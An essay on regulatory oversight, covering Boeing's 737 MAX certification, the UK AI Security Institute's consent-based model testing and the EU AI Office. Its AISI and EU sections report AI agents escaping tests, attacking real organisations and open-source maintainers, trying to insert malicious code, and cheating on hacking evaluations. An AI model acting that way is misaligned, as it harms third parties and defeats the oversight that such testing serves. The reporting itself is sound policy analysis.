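The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in certain conditions, so Boeing added software that automatically pushed the nose down, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 29 October 2018, false readings from that sensor activated MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 more.

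The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, but later delegated those too.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down the new MCAS software. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. This could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, counting Southwest's options to buy more aircraft. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. An authorised representative concurred. Boeing later told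 the House committee that the team had only decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the meeting record that name was for internal use only.

Representatives also knew of more direct warnings. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four representatives learned of this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The next year, after a test flight, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing colleagues decided that the behaviour broke no real requirement and made only minor adjustments. These two concerns foreshadowed the crashes but did not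 reach the FAA.

No rule required the representatives to pass on such concerns. They had recognised the dangers, so a lack of expertise does not explain the failure. The FAA had delegated the work to people who understood the software but had not made sure that their doubts would reach the agency.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA office responsible for pilot training for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The office agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

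Boeing also did not disclose the redesign to the FAA office that oversaw its delegated work. Both offices learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. FAA test pilots in a third office knew, because the change affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell their colleagues. Government employees also failed to pass on important information, so delegation was only partly to blame.

### Pressure from the employer

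In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives, and 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" while 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee obtained the results from a whistleblower. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told investigators that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

Under ODA, Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. This spared the specialists many routine questions, but the joint review concluded that it prevented representatives from raising concerns freely. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the older one had a stronger check, because engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. Manufacturers had employed some of those engineers too, so who pays the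 staff may matter less than who appoints them and whether they can speak directly to the regulator. However, one engineer's recollection cannot show that the older system produced safer aircraft.

### Powers that the FAA seldom used

The FAA could remove a representative who performed poorly, but it rarely did. In one case under the older system, more than three years passed between the agency's first concerns and its refusal to renew an engineer's appointment.

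The FAA was also slow to punish Boeing. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company. It settled them all for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing failed to meet its commitments over the next five years. The $12 million equalled about five hours of Boeing's gross profit in 2018. The investigations had found representatives promoting Boeing's interests, so the settlement barred the two most senior people in the ODA unit from advocating for the company. In June 2019 the *Washington Post* reported that Boeing had not met some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the additional penalties.

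FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. In a 2019–20 FAA survey, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff in the FAA's wider safety organisation responded, so the survey may overrepresent dissatisfied staff.

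The committee attributes the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's strict test requires evidence that the industry sought the change in policy, and there is some. After Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on certification, an FAA manager and a Boeing employee jointly chaired the group whose recommendations led the agency to expand ODA. But Congress had asked for industry's involvement, and the FAA's staff shortage was another reason to delegate. Boeing's silence about the redesign is weak evidence of capture, since an agency cannot choose to ignore what it has not been told. The decisions to overrule FAA specialists are stronger evidence, because the managers who made them had heard the objections.

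### The case for delegation

Flying on American airlines was very safe while the FAA delegated certification work extensively. From 2010 to 2018, the airlines had one passenger death while flying more than 10 million flights a year. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in two decades. Defenders of delegation can cite this record, but it also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. It excludes all 346 victims of the MAX crashes, who died on foreign airlines in a model that the FAA had certified.

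Replacing the representatives with FAA engineers would be expensive. If delegated work takes each of Boeing's 1,500 representatives only a tenth of their time, the FAA would need 150 more full-time engineers to do it, about six times as many as its Boeing office had. It would probably have to recruit many of them from the industry, and they would still know less about a new design than the people developing it.

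But delegation can worsen the lack of knowledge that justifies it. According to the joint review, the FAA's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the aircraft, unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe designs. They argued that engineers should check the riskiest features beforehand. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but MCAS was the kind of feature they wanted engineers to check.

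### The 2020 Act and the expert panel

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve each employee whom Boeing or another manufacturer of large aircraft selects for delegated work. It also prohibits managers from interfering with that work and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes like the MCAS redesign.

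The Act also ordered an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and the ODA programme. In February 2024 the panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*, 2024). Koenig (2024), writing for the Associated Press, reported that the panel saw a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers. Employees who checked the company's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation.

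Boeing had restructured its ODA unit by then. According to Patient Safety Learning's 2024 summary of the panel's report, the panel considered the new structure better but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that help decide who is furloughed. This seriously limits what the Act can achieve. Even if a law forbids interference, the manufacturer still sets its representatives' pay, and a representative would struggle to prove that a disappointing pay rise was a punishment.

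The panel's evidence has limits too. One member told the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress had not asked the panel to investigate specific incidents, although the panel did consider serious problems that became public during its work. In January 2024, for example, a plug covering an unused door opening came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* acknowledges help with the analysis from the agency's own ODA office. Asking employees about pressure is also easier than finding out what a manufacturer has failed to disclose, which may emerge only after an accident.

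The FAA accepted every recommendation in the *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In its statement on the report, the FAA assigned 44 to Boeing, seven to itself and two to both.

### What Boeing has regained

Boeing kept its ODA throughout, but the FAA took back the task of issuing airworthiness certificates for finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, after the crashes, and for finished 787s in 2022, because of production problems. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September, the FAA (2025) announced that it would let Boeing certify some aircraft again, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

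Over eight months, the FAA found that production quality was comparable in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the agency did. On 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) says this will free its inspectors to look for problems earlier in manufacturing. Boeing also benefits. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes regaining regulators' trust as crucial to the company's plans to increase production.

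The trial resembled the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, except that the two overseers' results were similar. That is encouraging, but Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the weeks and had a strong reason to perform well. The trial also concerned only production. According to Airways, the certificates cover individual aircraft and do not approve a model's design. MCAS was a flaw in the MAX's design, so even a correctly built aircraft would have had it.

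Another failure on the MAX was closer to what these certificates should catch. The approved design included an alert for pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on most of the aircraft, and an authorised representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the defect by the time of the Lion Air crash, without telling the airlines or the FAA.

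## The UK AI Security Institute: testing by consent

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test the most capable AI models, often before public release, but AISI has no legal power over the companies that build them. It cannot demand access to a model or stop a release, and it has no statutory right to publish over a developer's objection. The FAA was in almost the opposite position with the 737 MAX. It could ground the aircraft, but its engineers may have worked too little on it to judge its software.

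The British government set up AISI in 2023 and funds it, so AISI does not depend on fees from the companies it tests. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded body of its kind in the world. British regulators cannot make up for AISI's lack of powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that they can neither test AI systems before release nor block the release of a dangerous one.

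### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

AISI's access began with a promise by leading developers to let governments test their models before release. They made it in November 2023 at the first AI Safety Summit, which the government hosted at Bletchley Park. AISI had started such tests by February 2024, according to its own list of updates.

Some developers did not keep the promise. In May 2024 a committee of MPs reported that AISI had been unable to get access to certain models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes how the committee urged the next government to name any developer that had refused. Refusing could damage a developer's reputation only if someone named it, and AISI had no other penalty to threaten.

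The same month, at a second summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a policy for managing severe risks, assess its models before deployment, and be open about how it did this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports four later signatories. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy.

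The signatories also promised to tell the public what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing their models. A company could keep this promise by announcing that no government had tested its model. The Seoul commitments therefore gave AISI no right of access.

### What developers provide

AISI now relies on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in an August 2026 interview that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). AISI said in 2024 that it concentrated its testing on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

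The Institute can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement because anyone can download them. In 2026 it measured the hacking abilities of several, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Consent matters for the closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep on their own servers.

AISI's access to these developers' systems has deepened. In late 2024 AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A year later AISI examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it might act against its users' intentions. By July 2026 its staff were also attacking the monitoring systems that developers use internally, to find out how easily they fail.

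Developers also let AISI switch off some of the filters that stop the public from misusing a model. A test with the filters on mostly measures the filters, whereas AISI wants to know what the model could do if someone got past them. The public cannot test a closed model with these filters off.

The rules on publication are less clear. AISI publishes reports on its website. Its first results, in 2024, identified models only by colour, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, while its 2026 reports name the model and the developer. But some findings stay private. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes results feeding into "day‑to‑day engagement" with companies and national security partners. There are good reasons not to publish a weakness that a company has yet to fix, but outsiders cannot tell how many findings AISI has withheld, or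 at whose request.

### Results from Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The case for testing by consent rests on what AISI has learned from it. In April 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

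AISI cautioned that the result could not show whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. AISI noted that abilities can jump without a new release. A single test before launch would have missed this improvement, which is an argument for continuing access.

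Most developers run similar tests themselves. AISI, however, can compare rival companies' models because it gives them the same tasks, much as bank examiners compare banks in a horizontal review. It can also draw on what the security services know.

The release of GPT-6 Astra tested AISI's independence more directly. In the system card, the technical document released with Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI called the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors had flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to launch unauthorised attacks on software that other programs depend on.

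Both results could be right, because the two evaluations tested the model in different situations. OpenAI used coding tasks, while in AISI's simulations Astra attacked stand-ins for open-source software maintainers. The security company Socket argues in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's findings support the claim that Astra behaves better in the settings OpenAI tested, but do not establish that it will stay within its limits everywhere. OpenAI's figures alone would have given readers too favourable a picture.

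AISI tested Astra before OpenAI launched it. Nothing public suggests that AISI wanted a delay, but if it had, it could only have asked OpenAI for one.

### An incident in AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had been working on a simulated hacking challenge, and some had started to act against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human volunteer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

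AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no system for monitoring them live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI also admitted that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had been too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, announced tighter controls, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. In October it published an update on its security and an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

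The first report appeared on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and embarrassed Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI. AISI deserves some credit for being more open than the New York Fed was about the Beim report, although it had little chance of keeping the matter quiet. It had to warn the people the agents had targeted, as well as GitHub, which hosted the software project. OpenAI published its own account, stressing that another laboratory's models had taken all but two of the actions.

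The incident also showed that an overseer with deep access becomes a source of risk itself when it handles a dangerous model with its safeguards removed. No outside body was required to inspect AISI's precautions.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. Journalists asked whether AISI or its US counterpart had examined the model. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Google's reply did not address the question, although the company had given AISI earlier Gemini models to test. Detailed safety results did not appear for more than a month.

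In July an MP asked the government whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that AISI was in discussions with every major developer (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

The next month, 60 MPs and peers signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. The campaign group PauseAI published the letter, *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). The letter accused the company of failing to honour the commitments it had signed in Seoul. One signatory, Lord Browne, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such promises as optional. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.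 Google also said that it had shared the model with AISI, but only after the release.

Both positions are consistent with the wording of the commitments, which called for openness but set no deadline for publishing test results. Google could therefore argue that a late report still complied. The lawmakers had the stronger argument about the commitments' purpose, since people were already using the model by the time they could read about its risks. Google's silence about government testing is harder to defend, because signatories had promised to explain it. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. AISI could not have insisted on seeing the model earlier, and Google's only penalty was some bad publicity, mostly from journalists and campaigners.

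### When Washington objected

A year later a different weakness appeared. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official said the White House wanted to make sure the models were secure before the companies shared them with partners.

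Anthropic had already withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, saying it was available only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as one of two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI still saw some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra, thanks to its "trusted relationships" with developers.

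The interruption was short. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But the interruption showed that AISI needs more than the companies' consent, because most frontier developers are American and the US government can ask them to stop cooperating.

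A British statute would only partly solve this. Parliament could forbid companies to sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it. If the US government then refused to let the developer share the model for testing, British ministers would have to choose between waiving the rule and going without the model. Threatening to cut off the developer's access to British customers might help ministers negotiate, but few would want to carry out the threat.

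### How exposed AISI is to capture

The revolving door is one way developers could capture AISI. By February 2024 AISI had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, but departures to developers could matter more, because the companies can pay more than a government department. AISI's list of updates mentions arrivals but no departures to developers, so it doesn't show how often testers go on to work for the companies they have tested. A cooling-off period like the one for senior bank examiners would make such moves less tempting, but it might also deter the specialists AISI most wants to hire.

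AISI also does research with the companies it evaluates. In 2025 it published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on how attackers could corrupt a model's training data, and signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Joint research can still produce findings that are uncomfortable for developers, such as the Anthropic study's conclusion that corrupting training data may be easier than experts had believed. But a researcher who hopes to write another paper with a company's staff has a personal reason to stay on good terms with them.

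AISI's need for companies' goodwill probably carries the greatest risk. Its testers have more reason than the examiners at Goldman Sachs to worry that asking hard questions will get them less information. A company that dislikes a report can delay access to its next model, or cut testing from a week to a day, without giving a reason.

Some critics might see the change in AISI's remit as capture. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

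The change does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because there is no public evidence that developers sought it. It did not obviously favour them either, since the most severe risks stayed within the institute's remit. A greater worry is that the same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow. One department was responsible both for attracting AI companies and for the body that tested their models, which gave officials a motive for leniency much like the state bank examiners' concern for local jobs.

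AISI's published findings are the best evidence against capture. Besides its results on Astra and Mythos 5, in February 2026 it announced an automated method of breaking through the strongest defences developers had built around their models. In July it reported finding models cheating in every one of its hacking evaluations. A captured tester would have had good reasons to withhold all of this. But readers cannot tell from the published record whether AISI softened a finding or chose not to investigate a question, and for now most of the evidence about its independence comes from AISI itself.

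### Why the promised law has not appeared

Labour came to power in 2024 having promised in its manifesto to ensure that the most advanced AI models were developed safely. Observers expected a bill, but the government postponed even the consultation. According to a transcript published by UK Parliament, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". By autumn 2026 there was still no bill, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

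Economic growth is a large part of the explanation. Ministers want Britain to be Europe's leading destination for AI investment, and lighter rules than the EU's are part of the attraction. They also believe that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, as Narayan told Parliament in September 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). That approach suits a hospital or bank that buys an AI product, but it does little about a dangerous model that the developer has not yet released.

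AISI's success may have weakened the case for a law. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a member of the previous government opposed a single AI regulator and cited AISI as something Britain was doing well. Narayan has also treated legislation as a fallback, telling Reuters in August 2026 that the government would look at regulation if it came to seem a better way to protect the public, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. In the enforcement pyramid, such regulation would be a higher level that Parliament has not yet created. A company may take this threat seriously, but after two years of delay it could reasonably doubt it.

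On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI bill that would place stricter requirements on companies as the level of risk rises, and would cover those who design and build AI systems as well as those who use them. According to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, a single independent statutory body would enforce the law, with powers to set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. The committee would also ban some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques. The data protection regulator had told the committee that the challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) notes. That addresses only part of the committee's case, because privacy law was not written to control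 the release of a model that can attack computer networks.

The government's response has so far been modest. In his October speech Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and proposed using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to improve reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the plans. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports her warning that even the reporting duty might fall on the victims of an incident rather than AI companies. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, has introduced his own bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but bills without government support rarely become law.

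In November 2026 the Commons committee responsible for business and science proposed a different backstop. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, AISI would remain a technical adviser, and a separate regulator would have the power to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and block a release. Ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

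This division would let AISI's researchers keep working closely with developers while other officials made the unpopular decisions. It could also protect enforcement from the loyalties that form during joint research. But developers would soon realise that whatever they showed AISI could reach the regulator, and they might show it less. The committee therefore also wants a legal power to access models. Without one, the new regulator would still depend on evidence the companies chose to provide.

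## The EU AI Office: a year of duties without enforcement powers

The European Union already has the kind of law that the Commons committee wants for Britain. Its AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, can demand information from the models' developers, test the models itself and order a dangerous one off the European market. But the developers had duties under the Act for a year before the office had any of these powers. During that year it depended on cooperation much as AISI does, although everyone knew when its powers would begin.

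### Duties first, powers later

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties, which began on 2 August 2025. Every provider, the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. If a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

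The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and they form a fairly complete enforcement pyramid. Under the Act, the Commission can request information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), and require safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101), which comes to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

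The year before enforcement gave providers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. The Commission could not punish a company for ignoring its duties in September 2025, but it could impose a fine if the breach was still going on in August 2026. A company focused on its next release may not have looked that far ahead.

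IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology companies pressed the Commission in July 2025 to delay enforcement, and it refused. The EU later postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. It kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models, which is some evidence that the largest developers could not simply get the schedule they wanted.

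### How the office worked without powers

The office's main tool was the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how providers can comply with the Act. According to Torchio and Goodger's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), the Code is an interim measure while other bodies write the technical standards. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, each developer of a high-risk model writes its own framework for managing severe risks, and the AI Office can judge it against the Code. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite described, except that the office's enforcement powers began a year after the duties did.

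Companies had good reasons to sign. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way and, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, might face more information requests and model evaluations. Most of the relevant providers signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Commission also promised that in the first year the AI Office would work closely with providers, particularly signatories, to help them comply, EUbusiness reported. If a signatory had not yet fulfilled every commitment, the Commission would assume it was acting in good faith and would not treat this as a breach. A regulator playing tit-for-tat should begin this way, but the Commission was also telling companies that they would not be penalised for partial compliance until August 2026.

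Much of the contact took place in private meetings that the office calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as a "first tool of choice" that would continue, and if anything intensify, after the powers began. The office would use its powers where dialogue was not enough. Andreas Mätzler, who represents providers, called the approach before August 2026 "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

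The office still depended on the companies for information and access to their models. After Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, European politicians asked whether the office could cope with such a model. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, pointed out that complying with information requests and giving access to models would become mandatory in August. Anthropic had offered Mythos access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which advised her officials. In July, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described Brussels as still relying on negotiated access.

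The summer's most serious incidents came just before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. In mid-July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Commission officials said that both companies had told them privately before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This early notice is probably the best result of the year of cooperation. The companies were already legally required to report serious incidents, but nobody could yet have fined them for failing to do so.

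### Who shaped the Code

The Commission appointed thirteen experts in September 2024 to draft the Code, and about 1,000 participants from industry, research and civil society could comment. The fullest account of this process is *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The two groups interviewed insiders, some of them anonymous, and obtained confidential lobbying papers.

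They found that the experts who chaired the working groups held separate workshops for model developers. American companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and sources said that they never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers, which was true, although the developers had more access.

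Several provisions became weaker between the second draft and the third:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration", if foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities |
| Training data bought or taken from others | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
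| Copyright infringement through the model | Prohibition of infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to request the change on discrimination. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 to express "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the Act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Industry also objected, with Project DisCo, a blog run by a technology trade association, arguing that the third draft still went beyond the Act.

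Access narrowed further towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. Some people in the EU had begun to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, so a company could demand concessions by threatening not to sign. Nemitz, who had just retired as a Commission director, and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could adopt the Code by a legal act without the companies' signatures and make it the official standard for judging compliance.

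The critics also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. One, Wavestone, was helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. This objection looks like the weaker part of their case. Insiders said that the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, and a specialist in public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. However, summarising comments does give some influence over which ones the drafters notice.

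Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports a Commission spokesman's reply that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels. The claim about equal channels is hard to reconcile with workshops for model developers alone. A better defence is that developers know which tests are feasible, and that the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. The expert chairs do not appear to have responded publicly to the campaigners' report.

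This episode comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything in AISI's record. The lobbying papers record what the companies wanted, and the next draft moved towards it. The Act also provides a standard for the public interest, which some of its negotiators thought the drafts did not meet. But the evidence that lobbying caused the changes is incomplete. The US government was also pressing the Commission, and the Commission had made lighter regulation one of its aims. The chairs may also have agreed with the companies that the second draft demanded more than the law did.

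The campaigners wrote before the final Code appeared in July 2025, and the companies did not win every argument. One participant said companies resisted outside evaluation of models, but Virkkunen now treats testing by external experts as an obligation for the most capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The final text has also prompted a complaint, because the Code seems to exempt providers in certain circumstances from the Act's requirement to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use. When a member of the European Parliament objected, the Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to clarify this position (*Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting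 AI Act implementation*). If the Commission is right, a lobbyist who gets one weak clause into an otherwise acceptable code has a good chance of keeping it there.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Phrases such as "reasonable efforts" mean little until someone decides how much effort is reasonable. Companies that signed the Code discuss such questions with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. Campaign groups, copyright holders and independent researchers are not members, although tripartism would give at least one of them a seat.

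At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go ahead with a riskier model if a competitor has already released something comparably unsafe. Some developers may want these clauses in their safety frameworks. The argument for them is that the second release adds little danger and that a careful company gains nothing by falling behind. But if every developer has such a clause, one careless release can loosen the limits for all of them. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office emphasised that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

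This reading narrows an exception that companies would find very convenient, so a captured office is unlikely to have chosen it. The reading's value depends on what counts as exceptional. The office published an account of the meeting on 3 August, so the public could learn its conclusion. But such an account cannot show whether officials arrived with a stricter position and gave way, and the people most likely to object were not at the meeting.

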